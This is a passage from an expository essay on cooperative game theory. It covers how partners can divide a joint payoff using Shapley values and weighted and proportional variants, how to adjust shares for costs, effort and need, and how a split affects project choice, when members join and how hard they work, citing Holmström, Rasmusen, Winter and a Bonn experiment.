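Members 2 and 3 therefore get 4 separately and 4.50 merged, which contradicts the assumption.

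A rule can still prevent one of the two manoeuvres. The equal split never rewards a merger, because two members receive more than one merged member would. For convex games in which everyone can earn something alone, Knudsen and Østerdal also found a rule that never rewards splitting. Under this rule, members arrive in order of their counterfactual contributions, smallest first, and each receives what they add, averaged over the possible orders when contributions tie.

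Suppose A and B can earn 10 each alone and 100 together, so the rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose A enters as two companies that can earn 5 each alone and add nothing extra until all three members are present. The companies' counterfactual contributions are 85 each and B's is 90, so the companies arrive first and get 5 each, and B gets 90. This would deter A from splitting. But two unrelated people in the same position would also get 5 each, although all three members are equally necessary to earn the 100.

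### Fixing the list in advance

Teams can instead agree on a list of roles before the work starts and give one share to each role, however many people fill it. A laboratory could then name any number of authors, who would divide the laboratory's share.

Fixing the list of roles in advance stops members from splitting themselves into several contributors later, but whoever writes the list then decides the shares. Suppose A builds a product's hardware and B writes and tests its software. If the list has two roles, hardware and software, A gets 50 of a payoff of 100. If it adds testing as a third role, A gets 33.33. A and B would then argue about whether testing is a separate role, each knowing which answer would pay them more.

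A member can also make another member necessary. Suppose C is on the list but contributes nothing to the device, and B makes a binding promise to hand over B's half only if C agrees. The device then needs all three members, so B and C together get 66.67 instead of 50.

Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, study agreements of this kind, under which partners cooperate with outsiders only if all the partners consent. They prove that the equal split is the only rule that treats identical members alike and never lets a group gain by forming or dissolving such a partnership. So with a fixed list, preventing this manipulation completely means giving C a third from the start.

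A list of roles is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will fill them. A foundation can publish the roles and their shares before it invites applications, when no applicant has a reason to prefer more software roles than hardware ones. But A and B already hold their halves, so each knows what they would receive under every possible list.

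## Adjusting for unequal effort and cost

A and B get 50 each for their device even if one of them worked ten times as hard, because the worths do not measure effort. This is the most common complaint about equal shares.

Suppose that A must spend 30 to make one half and B must spend 60 to make the other. The device still sells for 100, so the project makes a profit of 10. If they split the 100 equally, A gains 20 and B loses 10. B will therefore refuse, and A will gain nothing.

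Before either has spent anything, a division that both accept must give A at least 30 and B at least 60. A and B can therefore bargain over only the remaining 10.

### Repaying costs first

The simplest adjustment is to repay both members' costs out of the 100 and divide the remaining 10 equally. A gets 35 and B gets 65, so each gains 5 after costs.

This is still the Shapley value, but with costs included in the worths. If neither member will spend anything without a deal, each is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 10, which they split equally. The payments are the same if the 30 and 60 are earnings that A and B give up to take part. Moulin's chapter *Fair Distribution* describes a pianist who earns $50,000 a year and a violinist who earns $100,000, who leave their jobs to form a duo that earns $210,000. If each first receives their old salary and they split the remaining $60,000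 equally, the pianist gets $80,000 and the violinist $130,000.

Once A and B have spent the money, A is worth −30 alone, B is worth −60 and the two together are worth 10. Their joint surplus is 100, and splitting it equally leaves A 20 ahead and B 10 behind, as before. The Shapley value does not repay money already spent, because B can no longer save the 60 by walking away. B should therefore settle the division before buying any materials.

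Members also need to be able to check each other's costs. Every extra 10 of cost that B persuades A to accept raises B's pay by 5. If B claims to have spent 70, nothing seems to be left after costs, so B gets 70, a real gain of 10, while A only breaks even. If both exaggerate by the same amount, the payments do not change, but if their claims add up to more than 100, they will abandon a project that was worth doing. Receipts can settle the cost of materials, but hours are harder to check, and members cannot repay effort they cannot observe.

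Repayment also has to allow for failure. Suppose the device sells for 200 or for nothing, with equal probability, and A and B must spend their 30 and 60 either way. If they repay costs only when the device sells, A gets 85 and B gets 115. B's average income is then 57.50, less than the 60 B spends. A and B can fix this by sharing the losses too. If the device fails, A pays B 15, so that each loses 45. If it sells, each gains 55, so each gains 5 on average.

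### Dividing in proportion to cost

A and B could instead divide the whole 100 in proportion to what they spent. A gets 33.33 and B gets 66.67, so each earns an 11.1% return. This is a natural rule for investors, who could have put the same money elsewhere at the same rate.

Moulin gives a different defence, arguing that people's earnings elsewhere can indicate how much they contribute. On this view the pianist should get $70,000 and the violinist $140,000. The argument is most convincing when contributions are partly separable, as with a famous singer and an unknown accompanist. It is weak for the device, because spending 60 on B's half does not make that half more necessary than A's.

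Moulin also describes a rule for contributions that are as hard to separate as those of two hands clapping. Everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets less than they gave up. The pianist and the violinist would each get $105,000. B must get at least 60, so A gets 40 instead of 50.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 20 | −10 |
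| Equal shares, but nobody gets less than their cost | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Costs first, the rest equally | 35 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to cost | 33.33 | 66.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

If the 30 and 60 are hours of work, choosing among these rules amounts to choosing a price for an hour. Suppose A and B pay themselves for their hours at an agreed rate and split the rest equally. At a rate of 0 they get 50 each, and at a rate of 1 they get 35 and 65. At a rate of about 1.11, pay for the 90 hours uses up the whole 100, which gives the proportional division. People who disagree about whether to reward hours or results may therefore disagree only about the rate. They may also want different rates for different people, since an hour of a surgeon's time usually costs more than an assistant's.

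Dividing the payoff in proportion to spending can even make waste profitable. If the device sold for 200, A would get 66.67 for spending 30. By wasting another 10, A would raise that to 80 and be 3.33 better off. If the team repaid costs first, the extra 10 would raise A's payment by only 5, leaving A 5 worse off.

### Choosing unequal weights

The *weighted Shapley value* gives each member i a positive weight wᵢ and divides every joint surplus in proportion to the weights:

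share of member i = sum over all groups S that include i of d(S) × wᵢ / (sum of the weights in S)

With weights of 1 for A and 2 for B, A gets 33.33 of the 100 and B gets 66.67. Shapley introduced this weighted version in his 1953 doctoral thesis for members who differ in ways that the worths do not reflect, such as bargaining skill.

The definitive treatment is by Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, who begin with a project that needs two people, one of whom must make the greater effort. They keep three of Shapley's axioms (efficiency, additivity and the null-member axiom) and replace symmetry, under which A and B must get equal shares, with two others:

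- *Positivity*: if a new member never lowers a group's worth, nobody gets a negative share.
- *Partnership*: some members are partners if none of them adds anything to any group until all of them have joined. Each partner must get the same amount as if the partners had first collected their total and then divided it among themselves as a separate project.

Kalai and Samet proved that the rules satisfying all five axioms are exactly the weighted Shapley values, if these include rules that give some members priority over others. A lower-priority member gets nothing from a surplus that also involves a higher-priority member.

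Fixed weights come from the partnership axiom. In an example from *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* (Ertemel, 2026), a project needs three members, who get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the payoff. The first two shares are in the ratio 3 to 2, so in a project that needs only those two members, they must get 3/5 and 2/5. Since the ratio between two partners stays the same whoever else is in the team, one number per person is enough to describe all the ratios. *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values* derives weighted values from weaker forms of symmetry instead. One requires only that members who depend on each other get shares with the same sign, so they gain or lose together.

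#### Where the weights come from

Kalai and Samet stress that their axioms do not determine the weights. They suggest basing the weights on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. For a single project that needs both A and B, choosing the weights is the same as choosing the shares, because any division in which both get something is a weighted Shapley value. The weights are useful only when A and B use them again in other projects.

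Weights are a poor way to cover costs, because costs change from one project to the next. Both members accept a division of the 100 only if B's weight is between 1.5 and 2.33 times A's. Suppose they agree on a ratio of 2, and in their next project A spends 60 and B only 30. A would then get 33.33 and lose 26.67. A and B would do better to repay their costs first and use weights, if at all, to divide what is left.

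The case for weights is stronger when members represent different numbers of people. Kalai and Samet show that if a group can act only when all its people take part, weighting it by its size gives it the same total as its people would get if counted separately. A similar argument supports rewarding hours. If each of A's 30 hours and B's 60 hours counted as a needed member, every hour would earn 1/90 of the payoff, so A would get a third and B two thirds. But a slow worker would then get more than a fast one for making the same part.

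Ertemel suggests finding weights by asking a neutral judge about projects that need only two people. The judge compares A's position with a lottery ticket for the whole payoff and states the chance of winning that would make the ticket equally attractive. If the answer is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, their weights are 1 and 2. A team of ten has 45 pairs to judge, and the answers must be consistent. If B's position is worth twice A's, and C's is worth three times B's, then C's must be worth six times A's. Consistent answers for pairs determine all the weights, but the same judge could still value positions in larger teams differently. The weights also reflect only the judge's opinion, which can be unfair.

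### When a larger weight lowers the share

Suppose musician 3 has to carry a drum kit to the evening job, and the trio recognises this by raising musician 3's weight from 1 to 10. Musician 3's share falls from 200 to about 159.

The duos that include musician 3 have joint surpluses of 600 and 400. Musician 3 has a weight of 10 and the other musicians each have a weight of 1, so musician 3 gets 10/11 of each surplus, or 909 in total. But the trio's joint surplus is −900, and musician 3 bears 10/12 of that, or 750, which leaves 159.

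| Musician 3's weight | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 375 | 308 | 217 |
| 4 | 370 | 330 | 200 |
| 10 | 380 | 361 | 159 |
| Extremely large | 400 | 400 | 100 |

Weights change how likely each order of arrival is. Kalai and Samet show that the weighted value is an average over random orders filled from last place to first. Each place goes to one of the remaining members, with probability proportional to weight. A heavier weight therefore makes a member more likely to arrive late. This is an advantage when the team needs everyone, but a disadvantage for musician 3, who adds only 100 when arriving last.

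Newton and Leibniz are the simplest case, because whichever of them arrives first gets all the credit for calculus. If Newton's weight is 2 and Leibniz's is 1, Newton arrives first a third of the time, so his share falls from a half to a third.

Guillermo Owen had pointed this out by 1968. In *A Note on the Shapley Value*, he suggested thinking of the weights as "coefficients of slowness to reach decision". Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, credits Owen with showing that the weights do not measure bargaining power.

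Haeringer's remedy inverts the weights whenever a joint surplus is negative, so a member with a large weight gets more of each gain and bears less of each loss. A larger weight then never lowers a member's share. But in the musicians' example, musician 3 gets about 866 of the 900, and the others get 26 and 8. In one of Haeringer's own examples, a member has to pay about 1 to take part, even though that member could stay out at no cost and never makes any group worse off.

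The trap cannot arise for A and B because their only joint surplus is positive. For the musicians, it is safer to include the cost in the worths. If musician 3 spends 60 to bring the drums, every group that includes musician 3 and plays earns 60 less. The Shapley values after costs are 390, 290 and 160, so musician 3 gets 220 of the fee instead of 200. The other two pay only 10 each towards this cost because they could earn 800 without the drums.

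### Taking the weights from solo worths

A team can avoid arguing about weights by using what each member could earn alone. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, define a rule that does this. It divides each joint surplus in proportion to its members' solo worths:

share of member i = sum over all groups S that include i of d(S) × v(i) / (sum of the solo worths in S)

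The proportional Shapley value can be applied to farming. Suppose one farmer owns 1 hectare and another owns 2, and the harvest from a given number of workers is proportional to the land they work. One person working all 3 hectares could harvest 60, and two people could harvest 90. The farmers could then harvest 20 and 40 separately, or 90 together. The ordinary Shapley value splits the extra 30 equally, giving them 35 and 55. The proportional one splits it in proportion to their separate harvests, giving them 30 and 60, which matches their shares of the land. If one farmer sells land to the other, these weights change too, whereas fixed weights would stay the same.

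This rule gives no answer for the original device because both solo worths are 0, so they don't set a proportion for dividing the payoff. Béal and colleagues define their value only when the solo worths are all positive or all negative, which excludes any team of two or more that needs every member to produce anything.

Small solo worths are also a problem, because amounts that hardly matter can decide almost the whole division. Suppose that A could sell one half of the device as scrap for 1 and B could sell the other for 2. A would get 33.33 of the 100. If the scrap prices were swapped, A would get 66.67.

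The rule does work if the 30 and 60 are earnings that A and B give up, because these are their solo worths. It gives A 33.33 and B 66.67, the same as dividing in proportion to cost. The payments are the same when A and B have already spent the money and their solo worths are −30 and −60. Béal and colleagues regard it as a weakness that members with more negative solo worths get more of a positive surplus. For A and B this is an advantage, because the member who has spent more gets the larger share.

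### Results, sacrifice or need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desert* describes an employee who works hard, is productive and loyal, and needs money because of health problems in the family. People may agree that this employee deserves a raise but disagree about why. A and B can't as easily leave the reason unsettled, because each reason leads to a different division.

#### Results

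The buyer pays for a working device, not for the effort of making it. If a careful worker could have made B's half for 40, repaying B's 60 in full leaves A with 35 instead of 45, so A bears half of the waste. If members are paid for results instead, each is responsible for the costs that only he or she can control, and nobody has to inspect anyone else's accounts. In a tradition going back to John Locke, people are also entitled to what their own labour produces.

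Moulin objects that this entitlement gives a precise answer only when one person's work does not affect what another's produces. A and B produce nothing separately, so there is no basis in the result for giving either a larger share. They would therefore get equal shares, and with costs of 30 and 60, equal shares would stop the project from happening.

#### Sacrifice

If the result gives no reason to pay A and B differently, the most obvious difference left between them is what each sacrificed. It is hard to see why A should gain 20 from a joint project while B loses 10. People also usually have more control over how hard they work than over how talented they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* distinguishes two versions of this view, one that rewards effort and one that compensates people for the costs of their work. Someone who enjoys a hard task would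 get more under the first than under the second.

Experiments suggest that people care about some kinds of sacrifice. Drucker found that a significant share of participants compensated workers for being given harder tasks, but none compensated them for being less productive.

Effort is hard to measure, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it usually has to serve a worthwhile goal to deserve a reward. Effort also depends on luck, since people work harder when they have better opportunities. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for this when they reward others, because they cannot be sure what someone would have done in equal circumstances.

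#### Need

The same 10 can be a small bonus to one member and a month's food to another. If B is rich and A is in debt, giving A the whole surplus by dividing the 100 into 40 and 60 does more good than any other division that B would accept. Moulin illustrates division by need with four children who want the same flute, one of whom has far fewer toys than the others. The argument for dividing by need is strongest in families and small communities, whose members have agreed to look after one another and may have nobody else to rely on.

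Dividing the payoff by need is less suitable for a business deal between strangers. A's debts have nothing to do with the device, and a rule that made B pay for them would encourage B to look for a richer partner. Most theories of desert cover only working adults and leave basic needs to other principles, such as public support. Paying by need can also cause resentment. In a field experiment by Bogliacino, Grimalda and Pipke, workers produced less when a coworker got a raise and they did not, especially if the raise was based on need.

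When a team needs every member, repaying each member's costs and splitting the rest equally seems the best starting point. This compensates members for what they gave up and treats them as equals in producing a surplus that none could have produced alone. Members can then give part of their shares to someone in need, without having to agree that need should determine everyone's pay.

The pay members deserve for past work is also different from the pay that would persuade them to work in future. If B has already finished the job, paying B more might be fair, but it cannot improve the device.

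## Whether the split makes members do their part

If A and B agree on a split before the work starts, the split can affect which projects they choose, when they join and how hard they work.

### Choosing a project

The essay *Shapley values* recommends choosing projects by the credit the Shapley value would give for them. In its example, Alice and Bob can each give $1,000 to a joint project P and together do 15 units of good, or each can spend the money on a separate project that does 10 units.

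If both choose by counterfactual contribution, they support P, because each counts all 15 units for supporting it and only 10 for a separate project. If they choose by Shapley share, each counts 7.5 units for P, so both choose separate projects and do 20 units of good between them.

The gap can be wider in a larger team. In the essay's example, twenty people can each do 10 units of good alone, or 100 units in total through a joint project that needs all of them. Each person's counterfactual contribution to the joint project is 100, so people who follow that figure join it and do 100 units in total. Each person's Shapley share is only 5, so people who follow their Shapley shares work alone and do 200 in total.

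Now suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back. Alice can complete P, which does 15 units of good, or fund her own project, which does 10 and leaves Bob's money wasted. She should complete P, but her Shapley share of it is still 7.5, so if she chose by Shapley share she would fund her own project and do 10 units of good instead of 15.

The total good in each case shows why both ways of counting can go wrong:

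| | Bob supports P | Bob funds his own project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice supports P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own project | 10 | 20 |

If Bob's choice is fixed, Alice can only choose between the two rows in his column, and she can use her counterfactual contribution to find the better one. If Bob is still free to choose, they can compare all four totals and agree on 20. They reached 15 using counterfactual contributions because each assumed that the other would support P anyway. Neither can then raise the total by switching alone.

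If one of the twenty people left the joint project, that person would destroy 100 units and create 10. Ten people leaving together would break even, and a larger group would do more good by leaving than by staying. The right choice therefore depends on how many people can decide together.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* criticised choosing by one's share of the total, and *shapley values ii* (Sempere, 2020) considers how the Shapley value fares against that critique. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates Parfit's point with two people who save two lives together, though neither could have saved anyone alone. If each would have acted whatever the other did, the other's action is as fixed as Bob's payment, so each should count two lives when deciding, not one.

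The Shapley value leads Alice to the right choice if the worths include Bob's commitment. Alice alone is worth 10, because she can fund her own project. Bob alone is now worth 0, and the two together are worth 15. Alice's share is 12.5, more than the 10 she would get credit for elsewhere, so she completes P.

If nobody has committed yet, the worths also need to include what members could do elsewhere. Suppose Alice and Bob's joint project P does 30 units of good, Alice's own project does 18 and Bob's does 5. If they split the credit for P equally, Alice gets 15 and leaves for her own project, and the total falls to 23. With the alternatives included as solo worths, Alice's share of P is 21.5 and Bob's is 8.5, so both prefer it. *Shapley values* gives an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley credit per dollar also maximise the total, but in this example that result fails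 if the worths leave out the alternatives.

The same reasoning determines which cost per life a donor should use. In the example where four parties each spend $5,000 and together save one life, a donor can count only its own $5,000 or the full $20,000. Suppose another charity can save a life for $8,000. If the other three parties will contribute anyway, the donor should contribute its $5,000 too. If all four are still planning their budgets together, they should give the $20,000 to the other charity, where it would save two and a half lives.

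People who work together repeatedly often can't tell whether a partner's choice is fixed. Suppose Alice and Bob both support P every year, and Bob may be doing so only because Alice does. If both stay for ten years, they do 150 units of good. If Alice leaves in the first year and Bob follows in the second, they do 10 units in the first year and 20 in each of the next nine, or 190 in all. But if Bob never follows, they do only 100. Alice needs to ask Bob what he would do, because she can't work it out from her share of the credit or her counterfactual contribution this year.

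A rule for dividing credit doesn't show members which projects to choose, because the best choice depends on the total good each option would do, given how the others will respond.

### Joining early or late

Once members have chosen a project, the way they are paid can affect when they join. If A and B were each paid what they add on arrival, both would wait outside, because only the second to arrive would earn anything. Lim's *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* studies this problem for teams of any size. In the model, an outsider drawn at random can take the next place or let someone else go first. Everyone joins eventually, so the only question is whether anyone gains by waiting.

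Suppose a team needs all four of its members to earn 100, and members join one at a time, each paid the amount their arrival adds. A member who accepts the first place gets nothing. Declining gives that member an equal chance of coming second, third or fourth, and so an expected payment of 33.33. When only two members have yet to join, one can decline the third place and collect the full 100 by joining fourth. Everyone gains by waiting, so the project may never start.

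Whether members gain by waiting to join depends on how contributions change as the team grows. For example, if one batch of data is worth 10, two are worth 16 and three are worth 20, the first, second and third to arrive earn 10, 6 and 4, so nobody wants to wait. Lim proves that nobody ever gains by waiting when contributions shrink. When contributions grow, someone always gains by waiting. Growing contributions also guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core, so the condition that keeps a finished team together makes its members slow to join.

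#### Payments that make timing irrelevant

Lim's remedy gives each member an account in every group that could form as the team assembles. The accounts in a group add up to that group's worth, and the accounts in the full team are the agreed final shares. When somebody joins, each member receives the change in their account. Each member's payments therefore add up to their final share, whatever order people join in.

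When a team needs every member, no smaller group earns anything, so each account stays empty until the last member joins and then rises to an equal share. For example, A and B get nothing when the first of them joins and 50 each when the second does. Most people would do the same without any theory, by agreeing to split the money when the job is finished.

The method is more useful when part of a team can already earn something. Suppose A can buy a copy of B's half of the device for 20, so A can earn 80 alone and the Shapley values are 90 for A and 10 for B. If A arrives first, A gets 80 at once and 10 more when B joins, while B gets 10. If B arrives first, B gets nothing until A joins, and then A gets 90 and B gets 10. Neither can gain by waiting, because each gets the same total in either order.

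Sometimes members have to pay money back. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn 800 as a duo, but their Shapley values in the trio add up to only 700. If they share the duo's fee equally, musician 2 must return 100 when musician 3 joins. Musician 3 receives that 100 plus the extra 100 that the trio earns, for a total of 200. Musicians 1 and 2 might refuse to admit musician 3 on these terms. Because the refusal would result from the division being outside the core, no timetable of payments can prevent it without changing the final shares.

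The incentive to wait can also be removed without making everyone indifferent to timing. Suppose three members are worth 0 alone, 60 in any pair and 120 together. If each were paid on arrival for what they add, they would get 0, 60 and 60, so nobody would want to go first. Lim calculates the smallest change to those payments that removes the incentive to wait and keeps the average share at 40. The second arrival gives 24 of their 60 to the first, and the third gives 16 to each of the others. The first member ends up with 40, the second with 52 and the third with 28. A member who declines to go first has an equal chance of getting 52 or 28, which averages 40, and so gains nothing by waiting.

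The details of such payments can change who gets what. Lim also considers a rule under which the new arrival may give up part of what they add, and the existing members split that part equally. If a device needs A and B but not C, the version closest to payment on arrival gives A and B 45.83 each and C 8.33. C adds nothing, but collects part of the compensation whenever C has joined before the device is complete, so A and B together get less than the 100 they could earn without C. This doesn't happen with the accounts, because their final shares are fixed at the start.

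None of these payments protects a member who spends money to join. If A has to buy materials before B has committed, and B never joins, the device is never finished. A, who would have been paid on completion, then loses the money spent on materials.

### Effort that nobody can see

A and B may both join on time and then do less than their best. Economists call the temptation to do this *moral hazard* when a person doesn't bear the full loss from cutting their own effort. Suppose that A and B each choose an effort e, and that their product sells for 100 times the square root of the two efforts multiplied together. Effort costs each of them 25 × e². The product is worthless if either does nothing, but a little extra effort by one can make up for a little less by the other.

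The total gain is largest when both choose an effort of 1. The product then sells for 100, their costs are 25 each, and under equal shares each gains 25. But if A cuts effort by 1%, the price and A's cost both fall by about 0.5. A bears only half of the lost revenue, so A gains by slacking, and so does B. If each responds to the other in this way, both end up with an effort of 0.5. The product sells for 50, and each gains 18.75 instead of 25.

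This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no way of dividing the revenue can make the best efforts an equilibrium in a team like this. His theorem applies when members see only what the team produces and pay out all of it, and when more effort by any one member always raises output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) explains the proof with almost no mathematics.

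Suppose A and B are both working at the best level of effort. If either works slightly less, so that output falls by 1, that person saves effort worth about 1. To deter A, A's pay must fall by at least 1 when output falls by 1. B's pay must also fall by at least 1, because B could have caused the same drop and nobody can tell who did. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 2, but there is only 1 less to divide. In a team of n members, total pay would have to fall by at least n.

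A and B's claims to any extra output overlap, just as their claims to the whole payoff do. To work as hard as they should, each would need to receive the full value of that extra output, but they cannot both have it. The theorem covers every division of the output, so replacing the Shapley value with another rule would not help.

#### Throwing money away

The best efforts can be an equilibrium if the team agrees to give up money when output falls short. A and B could agree to take 50 each if the product sells for at least 100 and nothing otherwise. If B chooses an effort of 1, A nets 25 by doing the same and gets no pay for doing less. Border shows that such a rule works whenever each member's payment exceeds the cost of their effort and the payments total less than the output.

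The agreement is hard to enforce if the product sells for 99. A and B would rather cancel the agreement and share the money than give it up, and if both expect this, the threat has no effect. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that the members would have to promise the money to an outsider. Holmström suggested a manager for this role, who would insist on being paid. But the manager would earn more when the team failed, so might help it to fail.

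Rasmusen found a way to deter slacking while keeping all the money in the team, if its members dislike risk. Under his "massacre" contract, members share normal output as agreed, but if output falls short, a random draw gives everything to one member and fines all the others. A member who slacks then faces a gamble instead of a safe payment, which deters slacking if members dislike risk enough or can afford large enough fines. Rasmusen proved that if any contract that pays out the whole output can achieve the best efforts, this one can. He also admitted that people may find random punishments morally distressing, and few partners would sign such a contract.

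### When neither can make up for the other

Holmström's theorem assumes that one member can raise output without the others' help, so it does not apply when output depends entirely on whoever does least. For example, if a device needs equal numbers of two parts, making more of one is useless without more of the other. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, prove that such partnerships can achieve efficient levels of effort while sharing everything they earn. Vislie (1994), in *Efficiency and equilibria in complementary teams*, also studies teams with complementary work.

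Suppose that the output is worth min(e₁, e₂), the smaller of A's effort e₁ and B's effort e₂. Effort costs A e₁²/4 and costs B e₂², so the same work is four times as costly for B. Any effort beyond the other person's is wasted, so both should choose the same level e. Their total gain is then:

e − e²/4 − e² = e − 1.25e²

This is largest at e = 0.4, where the output is 0.4, the costs are 0.04 and 0.16, and the total gain is 0.2.

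Each member will match the other's effort as long as their share of one more unit of output covers what that unit costs them. At effort e, an extra unit costs A e/2 and costs B 2e. A will therefore put in effort up to twice A's share, and B up to half of B's share. The lower of these two limits determines the output.

| A's share | B's share | Highest effort both accept | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
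|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.172 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.088 |

With equal shares, B stops at 0.25, and A has no reason to do more. Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 bring both to 0.4. One more unit then costs A 0.2 and B 0.8, which together equal the unit's value of 1, so the team can pay each member the full cost of the last unit. In Holmström's case it could not, because either member's extra effort alone would produce that unit.

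A would still prefer equal shares of the output, which bring A 0.109 instead of 0.040. B can make up for this with a payment that does not depend on output. If B pays A 0.06, and A gets 0.2 of the output and B gets 0.8, each gains 0.10. Repaying both costs and splitting the rest equally gives the same division, but here each member also has a reason to work. They need to know what effort costs each of them in general, but not how hard the other worked. If A could otherwise insist on equal shares, B would have to pay at least about 0.07.

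Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 make an effort of 0.4 possible but do not guarantee it. Any lower effort, including none, is also an equilibrium if both choose it, because working harder than the other person achieves nothing. Both gain most at 0.4, so they have good reason to agree on it before they start, but each has to trust the other to keep to it.

#### Output that shows who slacked

Legros and Matthews also found that the best efforts are usually achievable if members choose from a limited number of actions, because different people's failures often have different effects. Suppose that A and B can only work or shirk, and produce 100 if both work, 60 if only A does and 50 if only B does. An output of 60 shows that B shirked, so A can take all of it. An output of 50 shows that A shirked, so B can take all of it. If they split the 100 equally when both work, a member who shirks while the other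 works gets nothing instead of 50.

Legros and Matthews also proved that many teams whose members can vary their effort continuously can come close to the best result, even where Holmström's theorem rules out reaching it exactly.

### Making work the only equilibrium

In the original device example, the output is 0 if either member shirks, so it does not show who failed. This matters little if the only choice is between working and shirking. A member who shirks while the other works loses 50, so both will work if working costs each of them less than 50. Both may still shirk if each expects the other to.

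In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004), Eyal Winter asked how much it costs to remove this danger. In his model, an owner pays each worker a reward if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and cannot see who worked. Suppose there are two identical workers, and the project succeeds with probability 0.25 if neither works, 0.5 if one does and 1 if both do. Working costs each of them c.

If the other person works, working raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a reward of 2c is enough to cover the cost. If the other person shirks, working raises the chance by only 0.25, and the reward has to be 4c. Rewards of 2c each therefore allow two equilibria, one where both work and one where both shirk.

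The owner can rule out shirking most cheaply by paying one worker slightly more than 4c and the other slightly more than 2c. The better-paid worker will work whatever the other does. The other worker knows this, and so will work too. Splitting the same total of about 6c equally would give each worker about 3c, which is too little for anyone who expects the other to shirk. With equal rewards, the owner would have to pay about 4c each, or 8c in total.

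Winter shows that if each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before, the cheapest set of rewards gives every worker a different amount. Equal rewards are cheapest only if the last worker's effect is no larger than any earlier worker's. Tiny differences between workers can also decide who gets the larger reward. In one of Winter's examples, three workers have costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the rewards are about 8, 4 and 2, with the lowest-cost worker getting the most.

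#### What this means for partners

Partners who share the whole payoff are not trying to keep their rewards low, so they may not need unequal shares. Suppose A and B are the two workers and divide 100 if the project succeeds. The possible outcomes depend on the cost of working:

| Cost of working, each | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.50 | Both work | Both work |
| 12.50 to 16.67 | Both work, or both shirk | Can ensure that both work |
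| 16.67 to 25 | Both work, or both shirk | Cannot ensure that both work |
| 25 to 37.50 | Both shirk | Both shirk |

Both working would be the best outcome in every row. Unequal shares make a difference only in the second row. If the cost is 15, for example, shares of 62 and 38 make both working the only equilibrium, while equal shares do not. In the last row, A and B face a version of Holmström's problem. Each would need to be paid at least twice their cost to have a reason to work, and the payoff is too small to pay both of them that much.

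If A and B use unequal shares, they can toss a coin to decide who gets the larger one. Each then expects 50, which is their Shapley value. As with the random-proposer procedure, the division is equal only on average. They have to toss the coin before the work starts, because the shares affect effort only if both members know them.

#### Why it fails for an all-needed team

Winter's method depends on one worker's effort being useful even when the other shirks. In his model, each worker has a task, the project needs both tasks to succeed, and a task still succeeds with probability α if its worker shirks. The larger reward must be c/(α(1 − α)) and the smaller one c/(1 − α). These are 4c and 2c for α = 0.5, about 11.1c and 1.1c for α = 0.1, and about 101c and 1.01c for α = 0.01.

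If α is 0, one worker alone achieves nothing, as with half a device. Someone who expects the other to shirk therefore has no reason to work, however large the reward for success. In a team that needs every member, everyone shirking is always an equilibrium, whether or not the shares are equal.

Winter shows that equal rewards are enough to get everyone to work if workers can agree on a joint change of plan and each additional worker adds more than the last. In the example, 2c each would be enough. Each worker would gain c if both worked and 0.5c if both shirked, so a pair who found themselves shirking would both want to switch.

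Another way is for members to work in turn, each seeing what the previous one did. Winter found that this also lowers the rewards an owner needs to pay. In the example with chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, suppose A goes first and B's reward is just over 2c. B will then work if A works and shirk if A shirks. A's choice therefore changes the chance of success from 0.25 to 1, so a reward of just over 1.33c is enough to make A work. The total reward falls from 6c to 3.33c.

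When a team needs every member, working in turn removes the equilibrium in which nobody works. If A finishes one half of the device first, B can earn 50 by making the other half, and will do so if it costs less than 50. A can predict this, so A will start. Equal shares are then enough to get both halves made, as long as B can see A's work.

### Testing unequal rewards

Unequal rewards could backfire if people resent earning less than someone who does the same work. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested this with students at the University of Bonn, who worked in groups of three. Working cost each member 90 Taler, the experiment's currency. The group produced 20 units if nobody worked, 40 if one did, 65 if two did and 100 if all three did. In some groups, each member received 4 Taler per unit. In others, a random draw gave the members 3, 4 and 5 Taler per unit,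 so the total paid per unit was the same.

In theory, the unequal rewards will make everyone work. The first worker adds 20 units, so a member who expects no help needs at least 4.5 Taler per unit to cover the 90 Taler cost of working. The second worker adds 25 units and needs 3.6 Taler per unit, and the third adds 35 and needs about 2.6. The member who gets 5 Taler per unit should work whatever the others do. The member who gets 4 can then count on one other worker, and the member who gets 3 can count on two, so both should work too. If each member gets 4 Taler per unit instead, either everyone works or nobody does, depending on what they expect of one another.

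The groups made the decision six times, and the results were mostly as predicted:

| Rewards per unit | Share of decisions to work |
|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 72.2% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 91.7% |
| Member with 3 | 88.9% |
| Member with 4 | 88.9% |
| Member with 5 | 97.2% |

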